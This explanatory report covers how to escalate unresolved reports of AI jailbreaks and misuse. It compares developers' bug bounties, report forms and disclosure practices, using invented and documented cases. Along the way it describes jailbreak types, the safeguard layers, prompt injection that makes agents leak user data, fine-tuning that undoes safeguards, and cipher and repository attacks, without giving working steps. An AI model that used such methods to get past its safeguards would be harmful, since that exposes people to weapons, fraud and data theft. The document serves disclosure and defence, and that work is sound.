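# Escalating unresolved reports of AI misuse and jailbreaks to developers

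## What is an unresolved report, and what does escalating it mean?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build safeguards against harmful use into their models. Researchers, customers and other users sometimes find that these safeguards fail, or come across someone using a model to do harm, and some report it to the developer. A report is unresolved when the problem remains and the people who first received the report have either finished with it or never looked at it. Escalating the report means taking it to someone with more authority or a stronger duty to act, such as a senior reviewer in the same company or a government agency.

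Over about thirty years, the software security field has developed routines for handling unresolved reports, which AI developers have adopted unevenly. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI problems and judged the field to be "decades behind" software.

### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they get past

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that the model does something its developer wanted it to refuse. Jailbreaks differ most in how many kinds of requests they work on. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one task or a few.

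Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a universal jailbreak a little differently in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), as one that opens up an entire class of harmful behaviour. A technique that unlocked every kind of cyberattack and nothing else would meet this definition, but it would reach only the middle step of CNAS's three-step scale, below jailbreaks that work across several fields. A reporter and a developer can thus disagree about whether a jailbreak is universal before they discuss its risk. Anthropic also sets its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it counts a jailbreak as minor if only those requests get through.

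Developers do not expect to eliminate jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. The evidence supports that view, but defences vary a great deal. According to CNAS, testers spent more than 1,700 hours on one of Anthropic's defences and by January 2026 had found no universal jailbreak. In April the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

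A person filing a report may ask the developer to change any of the three layers that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists when describing the safeguards for its Astra model.

- **Refusal training** teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That gain came with a new model, so a reporter who has found a weakness in this layer may have a long wait.
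- **Safety classifiers** are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the harmful ones. A developer can replace them without retraining the main model. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks of the model's release. The price was that the classifier also stopped more harmless coding requests.
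- **Account monitoring** looks back over what users have done and searches for patterns of misuse. The developer can then restrict or ban the account. OpenAI also makes its models refuse more when an account looks risky.

A developer's response to a report can depend on which safeguard failed. When an AI researcher published an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model past its conversational refusals. The company said the classifiers guarding against the most serious dangers run separately, so they had not been bypassed. Anthropic may well have been right, but a person who reports only that "the model answered" invites the same reply. A better report would show what the answer would let someone do.

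### Flaw reports and misuse reports

Two invented cases show the difference between the main kinds of report.

A chemistry lecturer notices that a chatbot, which normally refuses questions about making toxic gases, answers them in full when the request takes a certain form. The lecturer describes the method to the developer. This is a flaw report because it concerns a weakness in the system, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

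A fraud analyst at a bank discovers that someone is using the same chatbot to write messages in the bank's name and is emptying elderly customers' accounts. The analyst sends the developer copies of the messages and whatever the bank knows about the sender. This is a misuse report because it concerns what a person or group is doing with the system.

The lecturer needs to reach someone who can change the model or its classifiers, while the analyst needs someone who can find an account and close it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company finds and closes accounts in cases of violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, trained reviewers read it in context, and the company bans the user, sometimes along with the user's other accounts. If there is an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police. The user can appeal the ban, but OpenAI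 describes no appeal for an outsider who thinks the company wrongly dismissed their report.

The evidence differs too. The developer can test the lecturer's method by rerunning it, but the analyst has only the model's output. OpenAI lets people report a ChatGPT conversation that someone has shared with them, but a fraudster does not share the conversation, so the developer has to trace the scam message back to an account.

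One message can contain both a misuse report and a jailbreak report. If the fraudster used a jailbreak, banning the account leaves the method open to others, so one team has to deal with the account and another with the jailbreak. But the fraudster may not have needed a jailbreak, since a polite letter about account security looks harmless to a classifier.

Existing reporting systems use other words for these things. Longpre and colleagues define four of them, set out here beside the two cases.

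| Term | Definition | In the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system | The chatbot answers the reworded question |
| Vulnerability | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident; security professionals use the word for software security threats | The same weakness, as a security team would describe it |
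| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident; safety engineers use the word | The same weakness, as a safety engineer would describe it |
| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations | The thefts from the bank's customers |

"Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms and covers problems whether or not they involve malice or have caused harm yet. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" have the same definition and differ only in which profession uses them, but the choice of word matters because some reporting forms accept only vulnerabilities. The boundary of "incident" is also unclear. Read strictly, the definition might cover the lecturer's own test, because it includes policy violations.

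The form that Longpre and colleagues built lets people report a problem without knowing the jargon. It asks whether the problem has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The lecturer would answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and the analyst would answer yes to both.

### Five ways a first report stays unresolved

A first report can reach the wrong team or get no answer. The developer can rule it out of scope, rate its severity too low, or close it while the problem remains.

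A report can go unresolved because it reached the wrong team. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often keep two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and that reporters confuse them. Suppose the bank's analyst writes to the address for software bugs. The engineers there reply, correctly, that the report describes no bug, but nobody forwards it to the team that could have banned the account that afternoon.

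Some reports are unresolved because the developer never answers, or because it gives outsiders nowhere to write. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that 36% of 264 companies selling AI products had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Where a channel exists, the reporter has to decide when to treat a slow reply as no reply. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles software vulnerabilities, gives a rule of thumb in *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* for cases where the two sides have already been in contact. The maker must have ignored repeated messages for at least two weeks, and the agreed publication date must have passed. If no date was agreed, six weeks must have gone by since the maker's last reply. The lecturer could wait that long, but six weeks is too long to help the analyst,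 whose customers are losing money every day.

A developer may refuse a report as **out of scope**, and jailbreak reports are especially prone to this. Only 11 of the policies that Piao and colleagues read mentioned jailbreaks, and only 3 of those 11 accepted them. Some companies will not pay for an out-of-scope report but still take it through another channel. A refusal on scope also doesn't settle whether the problem is serious. CERT/CC advises makers who can fix an out-of-scope vulnerability to handle it as if it were in scope.

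**Too low a grade.** The industry had no agreed way to grade jailbreaks when the Amazon finding reached the US government in June 2026, and the government and Anthropic disagreed sharply about how serious it was. The government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all users until 1 July. Anthropic held that the method had exposed only routine defensive work. Its tests showed that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Those are the company's own tests, but they are specific and support the lower grade. A claim that a grade is too low is therefore always one party's opinion, and escalating a report can also get it a higher grade than it deserves.

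A report can be closed too early. A developer may block the exact method in the report but miss similar ones. Anthropic's new classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers only that technique. Outsiders have trouble checking such fixes. As Longpre and colleagues point out, a model has no clean divide between an exploited and an unexploited state, and companies that run their models as online services can change them without users seeing a new version number. If the lecturer tries the method again and it fails, the developer may have fixed the problem, or the attempt may just have been unlucky. In the analyst's case, the developer bans the fraudster, who then opens another account. OpenAI says it takes steps to detect and stop new accounts opened by banned users.

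### Where a report can go next

Four terms from software security come up whenever people discuss the next step.

In *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a weakness tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. The purpose, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, is to reduce attackers' advantage while the maker deals with the weakness.

An *embargo* is the period in which the reporter agrees not to publish. CERT/CC regards it as a courtesy to the maker unless the parties have signed a binding agreement. It considers the embargo over once there is evidence that attackers are using the weakness.

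A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for valid reports. About 40% of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied ran one, and about another 16% had a formal programme that accepted reports but did not pay for them.

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith and within set rules. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel want developers to offer one because terms of service that forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection can deter researchers.

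All four suit the lecturer better than the analyst. The bank has done no testing, so it has little need for a safe harbour, and an embargo would protect nobody while the thefts continue.

From the first refusal or silence, a report can travel in four directions.

**Review inside the developer** sends the report to someone more senior or to a team with different expertise. It is the least risky step for a jailbreak, because the details stay with the company that can fix it. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock, and OpenAI has a 24-hour programme for investigating new findings. Both should speed up the first review of a report, but neither announcement gives the reporter a right to a second review.

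**A privileged channel** is open only to vetted people or organisations, whose reports are handled faster or more fully. A bank that sees fraud every day could plausibly be a member, but a lecturer with a single finding, however good, probably could not and may have to persuade a member to pass it on.

**An outside coordinator** passes reports between the people who find problems and the companies that make the models. This is most useful when one jailbreak works on several companies' models, since the lecturer would otherwise have to find and fill in a separate form for each company. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send a report to everyone affected and decide how long to wait before telling the public. CERT/CC already does similar work for software.

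**Escalating to a government or publishing the report** means the developer no longer decides what happens next. CNAS wants two US bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to run a standing process that would take in reported jailbreaks, reproduce them, judge their severity and authorise disclosure. As for publication, CERT/CC considers a reporter's implied obligation to the maker over once the maker has reviewed the report and declined to act.

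A reporter doesn't have to try these in order. The analyst can call the police and warn the bank's customers on the first day. The warning may tip off the fraudster, but nobody would learn a new method from it. The lecturer has a harder choice, because publishing the full method would make it available to anyone who wanted to make a toxic gas.

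## Where can someone report a jailbreak or misuse today?

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for reporting jailbreaks, but these cover little besides biological weapons and hacking. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties. Anyone with another kind of jailbreak, such as the chemistry lecturer, has to use an email address, a general form or a feedback button. The bank's analyst is in much the same position, because the analyst is reporting a criminal and bug bounties pay for reports of flaws.

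OpenAI and Anthropic publish terms for most of their channels. For the other three companies, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the channels as of August 2026. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. They are campaigning for better channels, so they aren't neutral, but much of their evidence is the companies' own wording.

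| Channel | What it covers | Who may use it | Payment | Receipt or reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company secrets, ways round account bans; no jailbreaks | Public programme | Yes, amounts not stated | None stated |
| OpenAI: private biology bounties | Jailbreaks that produce dangerous biological content | Accepted applicants, while a campaign runs | Yes, amounts not stated | None stated |
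| OpenAI: Report Content form | Content that breaks OpenAI's policies | Users and developers | No | None stated |
| Anthropic: Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Accepted applicants, all year | Up to $35,000 | None stated |
| Anthropic: public jailbreak form | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Anyone | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic: HackerOne cyber programme | Jailbreaks for hacking with Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | No | None stated |
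| Anthropic: two email addresses | Other jailbreaks and safety problems | Anyone | None stated | None stated |
| Google: feedback button and legal form (August 2026) | A particular answer from the model | People using the product | None stated | No receipt from the button; no promise of action from the form |
| Meta (August 2026) | Bug bounty excludes jailbreaks; Barton-Cooper and Gleave name no other route | – | – | – |
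| SpaceXAI: safety@x.ai (August 2026) | Problems with the model, which its bounty excludes | Anyone | None stated | Automated reply in the one documented case |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a way to appeal if it rejects a report made through these channels, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention none at the other three companies.

### Jailbreaks at OpenAI

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that could cause harm but are not security vulnerabilities. The first kind OpenAI (2026) lists is an attack on an AI agent, a model that takes actions for a user. For example, someone might hide instructions in a web page that make the agent leak the user's data. OpenAI accepts the report if the attack works at least half the time. According to Piao and colleagues, Meta has rejected some reports of AI problems because researchers cannot reproduce them consistently.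 A threshold like OpenAI's is a simple way to address that objection.

The programme still excludes jailbreaks, including serious ones. OpenAI gives two minor examples of what it doesn't want, a model that uses rude language and a model that repeats what any search engine would find. It may still pay for a flaw outside its list if the flaw creates a direct path to user harm and the company could take a specific step to fix it.

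The lecturer could try this, though the second condition looks hard to meet. OpenAI has argued in the past that model problems don't suit bug bounties because these problems are not separate vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. A triage team that still holds that view will seldom conclude that a jailbreak has a specific fix.

OpenAI's staff can move a report between the Safety Bug Bounty and the older Security Bug Bounty, which takes ordinary software vulnerabilities. This should help people who pick the wrong one. The company doesn't say that staff will also forward a jailbreak to the people running its biology bounties.

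OpenAI runs those biology bounties as occasional private campaigns, and researchers apply when one opens. Campaigns have covered ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and, later, GPT-5.5. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement, which has drawn a lot of criticism. A biologist who finds a jailbreak between campaigns has no dedicated place to send it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to keep such programmes open all year and to cover many kinds of harm.

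### Jailbreaks at Anthropic

Anthropic keeps its main jailbreak bounty open all year. Researchers apply through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic then gives them a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the classifiers switched on. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a jailbreak has to produce detailed answers across a wide range of the questions. The company pays up to $35,000 for each new jailbreak, on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It grades submissions with an internal rubric and at its sole discretion.

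People who don't want to join, or whom Anthropic turns down, can use a public form. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) limits the form to universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. The form was available by March 2026, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to disclose a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is too strong for biology at Anthropic. It is closer to the truth for the other three kinds of weapon. The lecturer's method doesn't qualify for the form because it concerns toxic gas, and it may also work on too few requests to count as universal.

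Anthropic's third programme covers jailbreaks related to hacking. In July 2026, after the government intervened over Fable 5, Anthropic invited security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in that model through HackerOne. Anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Participants may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

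Anthropic has published a list of what its cyber classifiers are meant to stop, so a researcher can judge in advance whether a finding is likely to interest the company. The list includes ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and writing malware. For now it also includes much of the work of professional security testers, such as breaking into a client's systems with permission, because Anthropic can't tell professionals from criminals. These classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, though Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of the activities not on the list. A jailbreak for writing fake letters from a bank would therefore be a poor fit for the programme.

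Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the hacking programme is open and the biology programme closed because of the government's pressure over Fable 5, and the timing supports them. There is also a safety case for treating the two differently, because defenders can often patch the software a hacker would attack faster than anyone can protect people against a new pathogen. That is a reason to keep biological methods secret, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's agreement also covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

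Other reports go by email, and Anthropic has published two addresses for them. In the May 2026 policy for its public bug bounty, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and harmful content and asks people to report them to modelbugbounty@anthropic.com. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives usersafety@anthropic.com for the same purpose. Either way, the company wants enough detail to replicate the problem. The lecturer would probably do best to email the newer address and copy in the older one.

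Both policies include a promise to acknowledge submissions within three business days, but it is worded for security vulnerabilities, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it covers jailbreaks reported by email. It is also unclear whether the safe harbour in these policies covers such reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this kind of protection may not clearly apply to jailbreaks when a company has excluded them from its security channels.

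A problem may remain unfixed even after a developer acknowledges the report. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand Greek news report, a researcher complained in December 2026 that Anthropic had marked a jailbreak as resolved while it still worked and had then ignored further messages.

Anthropic is stricter about deadlines when it reports problems to others. Its Claude models find vulnerabilities in other organisations' software, and from January 2027 it will give those organisations 30 days to fix serious ones before it publishes them. If an organisation doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, these deadlines don't generally apply to bugs that outsiders report to Anthropic. A jailbreak can be harder to fix than an ordinary software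 bug, so 30 days might be too short. The 15-day deadline to respond would be easier to adopt for jailbreak reports, since a developer can reply before it has a fix.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google's AI bounty accepts three of the four kinds of prompt-based attack it distinguishes, and it sends reports about forbidden content elsewhere. Google has given several reasons for refusing jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues quote it as saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that it may not be feasible to mitigate jailbreaks completely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add a third reason, that fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

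The argument about sessions makes sense for an ordinary security bounty, which exists to stop one person from getting at another's data. It applies much less to the lecturer's case, because a toxic gas would harm people outside the session. The other two reasons are true of jailbreaks as a whole but are weaker when applied to a single jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and Anthropic's quick replacement of a classifier after the Amazon finding suggests they are right. Google may have good reasons not to pay for each jailbreak, but it would still benefit from giving people somewhere to report them.

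Google instead offers reporting inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it offensive or unsafe, or say that the model took a harmful action. Google sends no receipt, and the user can't track the report. A user can also report a legal problem and explain why the content is unlawful in their country, but Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Neither route has a place to describe a method, so the lecturer could show Google one dangerous answer but couldn't properly explain how to get more.

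SpaceXAI's bounty terms exclude problems with the model and direct people to safety@x.ai instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. This is one case, and it is more than a year old. It is still worrying, because a professional followed the company's directions and sent evidence of nearly the worst thing a model can do.

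Meta likewise excludes jailbreaks from its bounty. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has a panel of experts grade developers' safety practices. In summer 2026, the panel gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment, SpaceXAI a D-, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ each. Google got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have jailbreak programmes, so the panel clearly considered much more than reporting channels.

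### Reporting misuse

OpenAI's Report Content form is probably the analyst's best option among the forms described here. OpenAI designed it for general users and developers, and it has between six and nine required fields. Longpre and colleagues classed it as a form for safety incidents, whereas OpenAI's security form is only for vulnerabilities. The Report Content form is designed mainly for reporting content, while the analyst mainly wants to report a person, but the analyst can still submit the scam messages as evidence.

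The analyst could email Anthropic at usersafety@anthropic.com, the address the company gives for jailbreaks and other safety issues. Anthropic's help centre also has pages on reporting and removing content from Claude. Google's thumbs-down button wouldn't help, because it is for the person who received the answer, who in this case is the fraudster. Google's legal form fits better, since fraud is illegal everywhere, but it too is designed for complaints about content.

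OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers methods of evading account restrictions, suspensions and bans. If a researcher works out how the fraudster keeps getting back in after each ban, that finding may earn a reward, even though the analyst's original report could not.

Sexual images of children, whether real or AI-generated, need separate handling. Possessing or sending them can be a crime, even when they are attached to a report as evidence. Child-safety organisations told Longpre and colleagues that reporting forms should direct people to specialist bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Google's bounty programme directs researchers to its legal-content form.

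### How typical are these channels?

In broader studies of reporting channels, Longpre and colleagues closely examined a few well-known systems, and Piao and colleagues tallied what many companies say in their policies.

Longpre and colleagues studied the 12 reporting systems that people in the field discussed most. Four belong to developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). The others belong to security bodies such as CERT/CC, public databases of AI incidents, and organisations such as the OECD, whose reporting framework isn't yet open to the public. The researchers compared every field on the forms and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The security researchers among them tested an early version of the team's own form by reporting real flaws they had already found. The team identified five problems.

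1. People have trouble finding the channels and learning what will happen to a report. Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, 9 allow public disclosure, and 8 coordinate with other organisations.
2. The scope is often unclear. Some systems take only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and they sort flaws and harms into categories that don't match.
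3. The forms collect very different information. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while the one run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has 53. Most collect little more about the system than the model's name, although developers also need to know the version, how the person reached it and in which country.
4. Reports tend to stay where they arrive. The team found little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect several models.
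5. Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal to possess. Only the AI Incident Database had such guidance on its form.

The third problem has no perfect solution. A long form speeds up triage, but it puts people off, and those with no professional reason to persist are the most likely to give up. The fourth problem makes this worse. Anthropic asks anyone whose finding affects several companies to report it to each one separately. A flaw that affects many systems might require a dozen reports, and filling in the forms could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The paper introduces a tool for sending one report to many recipients.

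A sample of 12 prominent systems can't show how common a practice is across the industry. Piao and colleagues come closer with 264 companies, which they took from product lists in nine AI categories compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They followed policy changes up to August 2025 and found 168 policies, in which 48 of the companies mentioned AI problems. Companies that make models did better than the rest. About half mentioned AI, and only 8% had no reporting channel.

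The researchers sorted the companies into three groups by how they treat AI problems.

| Group | Companies | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Explain how to report AI problems, in some cases through a separate channel without rewards |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Accept security reports but say nothing about AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Have no channel (96 companies) or refuse AI reports (7) |

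A company can belong to the proactive group and still refuse jailbreak reports. Google and Meta are among the nine companies the researchers call active supporters of AI reports, because they explain their rules well and encourage other kinds of findings. OpenAI is in the same broad group, as a company that excluded AI problems from its bounty but offered another way to report them.

Companies are much more likely to accept reports of problems that closely resemble ordinary security failures. Every policy that mentioned access to other people's data accepted reports about it. Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, the kind of attack that hijacks an agent, 10 accepted reports. Only 10 of the 22 that mentioned harmful or insecure output did so, and jailbreaks, as noted earlier, were accepted even less often. Only 5% of all the companies accepted reports about discrimination, toxic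 content or misinformation, although these made up 41% of the public incidents that the researchers linked to companies in the sample. The 41% figure comes from a database that relies on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of problems that make good stories, but the gap is too large for news coverage to explain all of it.

Companies' policies don't always match what they do. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, didn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy but had fixed at least one prompt injection attack. Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI shows that a published address can also be less useful than it appears.

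Both studies are now partly out of date. OpenAI has since opened its Safety Bug Bounty, which offers rewards for reports of some kinds of AI abuse that previously had only an unpaid route. Anthropic has started its programme for cyber jailbreaks. It has also closed its older vulnerability disclosure programme and now sends people to its public bug bounty. The Anthropic form that Longpre and colleagues examined, one of the three that allowed anonymous reports, belonged to the older programme. But the rules for jailbreaks outside biology and hacking had barely changed by August 2026.

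## Why do first reports go unresolved?

A reporter's best next step depends on why the first report failed, but the reporter often can't tell. Rich Barton-Cooper, for example, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI and received only an automated reply. Perhaps nobody read the inbox, or perhaps the team had a backlog, thought the danger was small, had no fix, or was following a lawyer's advice.

Most evidence on these causes comes from people who filed reports, many of whom describe their experience in a paragraph or two of a research paper. Their accounts show that such failures happen but not how often.

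### The wrong inbox

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how its researchers emailed a jailbreak report to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and wrote again on 20 May. They received no meaningful feedback and found no other way to report a jailbreak to the company, although Anthropic's bug bounty policy from that month gives a different address. They then wrote to individual Anthropic researchers whose email addresses they had found on published papers. One replied, took a detailed report and promised to pass it to the relevant teams. They also contacted OpenAI, whose support staff thanked them and forwarded the findings themselves.

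Barton-Cooper and Gleave have also had to approach people they knew on the right teams, and they point out that most researchers don't have these contacts. Anyone can write to an email address listed on a paper, but they then depend on a stranger being willing to answer.

Sometimes a report needs to go to a different company. Many firms build products on a model they don't control, and Piao and colleagues warn that a researcher may not know whose model it is. They want these firms to forward reports to the model's developer or to say publicly which AI services they use.

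Misrouting should be the easiest failure to fix, because nobody has to change their mind about the report. Within a company, staff need a rule to forward reports they can't handle. If the flaw is in another company's model, an outside coordinator can find the right recipient.

### Out of scope

Companies give several reasons for excluding AI problems from their reporting programmes. Piao and colleagues found that eight companies wanted more evidence of impact and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five objected that researchers couldn't reproduce the problem reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch it.

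A report can also go unresolved when the problem involves more than one company. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes an attack on AI coding agents through repositories, the online folders where programmers share code. GitHub, which hosts repositories, replied that its site was working as intended. It considered the report out of scope because, in its view, the risk came from agents that invent repository names and trust what they find there. Google filed a bug with the product team responsible and promised to tell the researchers what the team decided.

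GitHub interpreted its own rules fairly, but every company involved could give a similar answer. A researcher who gets such an answer gains little by resending the report to the same programme. A better option is to find someone who can act outside the programme's rules, as Google's product team could. The researcher can also add evidence of harm, which sometimes leads to an exception.

Developers do accept some flaws in a model's safeguards as security bugs. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes a way to undo safeguards through fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a model further on their own data. The researchers told OpenAI about it on 17 January 2025 and formally submitted it as a security bug six days later. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and paid them a bounty on 21 February. One case can't show whether the formal submission made the difference, but OpenAI was able to deal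 with this report in about a month.

### Too many reports, and too many bad ones

A good report can get lost among bad ones, as an example from outside AI shows. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) examined services that leaked customers' data through links in text messages. The researchers emailed the services steps for reproducing each flaw, along with a video or other evidence. They got no response for 132 web domains and couldn't reach anyone for another 27. One company explained that it was "overwhelmed with the volume of scam bug reports" and had assumed this was another.

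That is one company's explanation, and the others may have been silent for different reasons. The encryption key another service offered for confidential reports had expired nearly three years earlier, which looks more like neglect than overload.

AI can worsen the problem by making plausible reports easy to write. Piao and colleagues found two companies with rules on automated testing or AI-generated reports, including a requirement that researchers disclose their use of AI. These rules don't show how many AI-generated reports AI developers receive.

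An overloaded team could still send standard replies. In *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, an undated thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user complains that detailed reports get no answer and suggests telling people when their report is a duplicate, badly written, inaccurate, about someone else's product or already resolved. The complaint is anecdotal, but the suggestion is good because people could then stop following up on duplicates and rewrite unclear reports.

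A privileged channel also helps staff handle the volume of reports, because they already know that its members send reliable ones. If a coordinator first checked a finding from an outsider such as the chemistry lecturer, that could give the developer a reason to read the report.

### Disputes over severity

Adam Gleave's experience suggests that a good reputation gets a report read but doesn't determine how the developer responds. Gleave's testing group, FAR.AI, works for many developers and has contacts at others. Gleave says developers still dispute how serious its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a particular finding.

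This is one side's account, and Gleave doesn't say which developers did what. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a motive to rate findings as less severe, since they like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing. That is plausible, but testers also have a motive to exaggerate severity, because a serious finding brings them more attention.

Companies can also respond differently to the same flaw. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a privacy flaw that could reveal the topic of an encrypted conversation with a language model. In June 2025, 28 providers were notified of the flaw. By November, OpenAI, Mistral AI, xAI and Microsoft had fixed it, and Microsoft had rated the risk as moderate. Other providers declined to fix it, for various reasons, and several never answered despite repeated messages. Some of the refusals may have been justified, since the risk can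 vary with how a provider runs its service.

xAI fixed this flaw in August 2025, only two months before Barton-Cooper's report. So the company was able to act on outside reports, at least when they concerned privacy. The privacy researchers also had help from Microsoft's security team in notifying providers, and that may have got them attention that a lone researcher couldn't get.

Sending a report again won't help when the two sides have the same evidence and still disagree. The report needs a reviewer who didn't make the first decision, preferably one outside the company. The dispute over Fable 5 also shows why that reviewer must be free to lower a grade as well as raise it.

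### No known fix

A developer may accept that a flaw is real and still have no good way to remove it. One reason OpenAI has given for excluding misinformation from its bug bounty is that solving such problems "usually requires significant research". Fixes often do require research, but an older case suggests that a flaw can remain even when someone has proposed a fix.

Nicholas Boucher and colleagues at Cambridge found two related ways to deceive computers with text that looks normal to people. One affected language systems, such as translation software and toxic-content filters, and the other affected programming tools. The team told the suppliers of both and in 2022 published a study of what happened. *Talking Trojan* (2022), a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes the disclosure as a rare chance to see who fixed a flaw quickly, reluctantly or not at all.

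| | Language systems | Programming tools |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers told before publication | 4 | 19 |
| How the team told them | Messages to contacts at the companies | Bug bounties, emails and CERT/CC, with a 99-day embargo |
| Press coverage | Much less | Wide |
| Response by 2022 | Google had acted and Microsoft was working on a fix | Most development teams had acted, some after prodding |

The numbers of suppliers and their responses come from a separate post on Light Blue Touchpaper. More than two years after the first messages, Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, found virtually no changes to the language systems except at Google, whose translation system had become resistant to some versions of the trick but not all.

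Boucher gives several possible reasons. Retraining a large model takes time and money. Data scientists may be less used to shipping urgent fixes than programmers who build operating systems. Security teams and machine-learning teams may each expect the other to deal with the problem. The time and money needed for retraining can't explain everything, because the researchers had suggested cleaning up the text before it reached the model, which would not have required retraining.

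The makers of language systems may have done less than the makers of programming tools partly because they faced less pressure, so the comparison isn't a clean test of AI against ordinary software. The makers of programming tools faced a publication date and much more press interest. The researchers had also obtained official identification numbers for the flaw in those tools, and they noticed that companies paid more attention once the numbers appeared in the researchers' emails.

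The study is dated because its disclosures took place before ChatGPT existed, and developers can now often change a classifier instead of the model. But a jailbreak report can still involve several teams, and each may think another should act.

A reporter who is told that no fix exists can ask for a smaller measure, such as a new classifier or closer monitoring of accounts that use the method. The request should go to someone with authority over all the teams involved. If that fails, a coordinator can set a publication date, although publishing is hard to justify while a dangerous method still works.

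### A victim's report about a user

Misuse reports can fail for the same reasons, with more immediate consequences. In a *Complaint* (2026) that the law firm Edelson PC filed in a California court on 9 April, a woman suing as Jane Doe says she warned OpenAI that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to stalk her. Her claims are allegations. She hasn't had direct access to his chat logs and relies largely on material he sent her and on emails to OpenAI in which he copied her.

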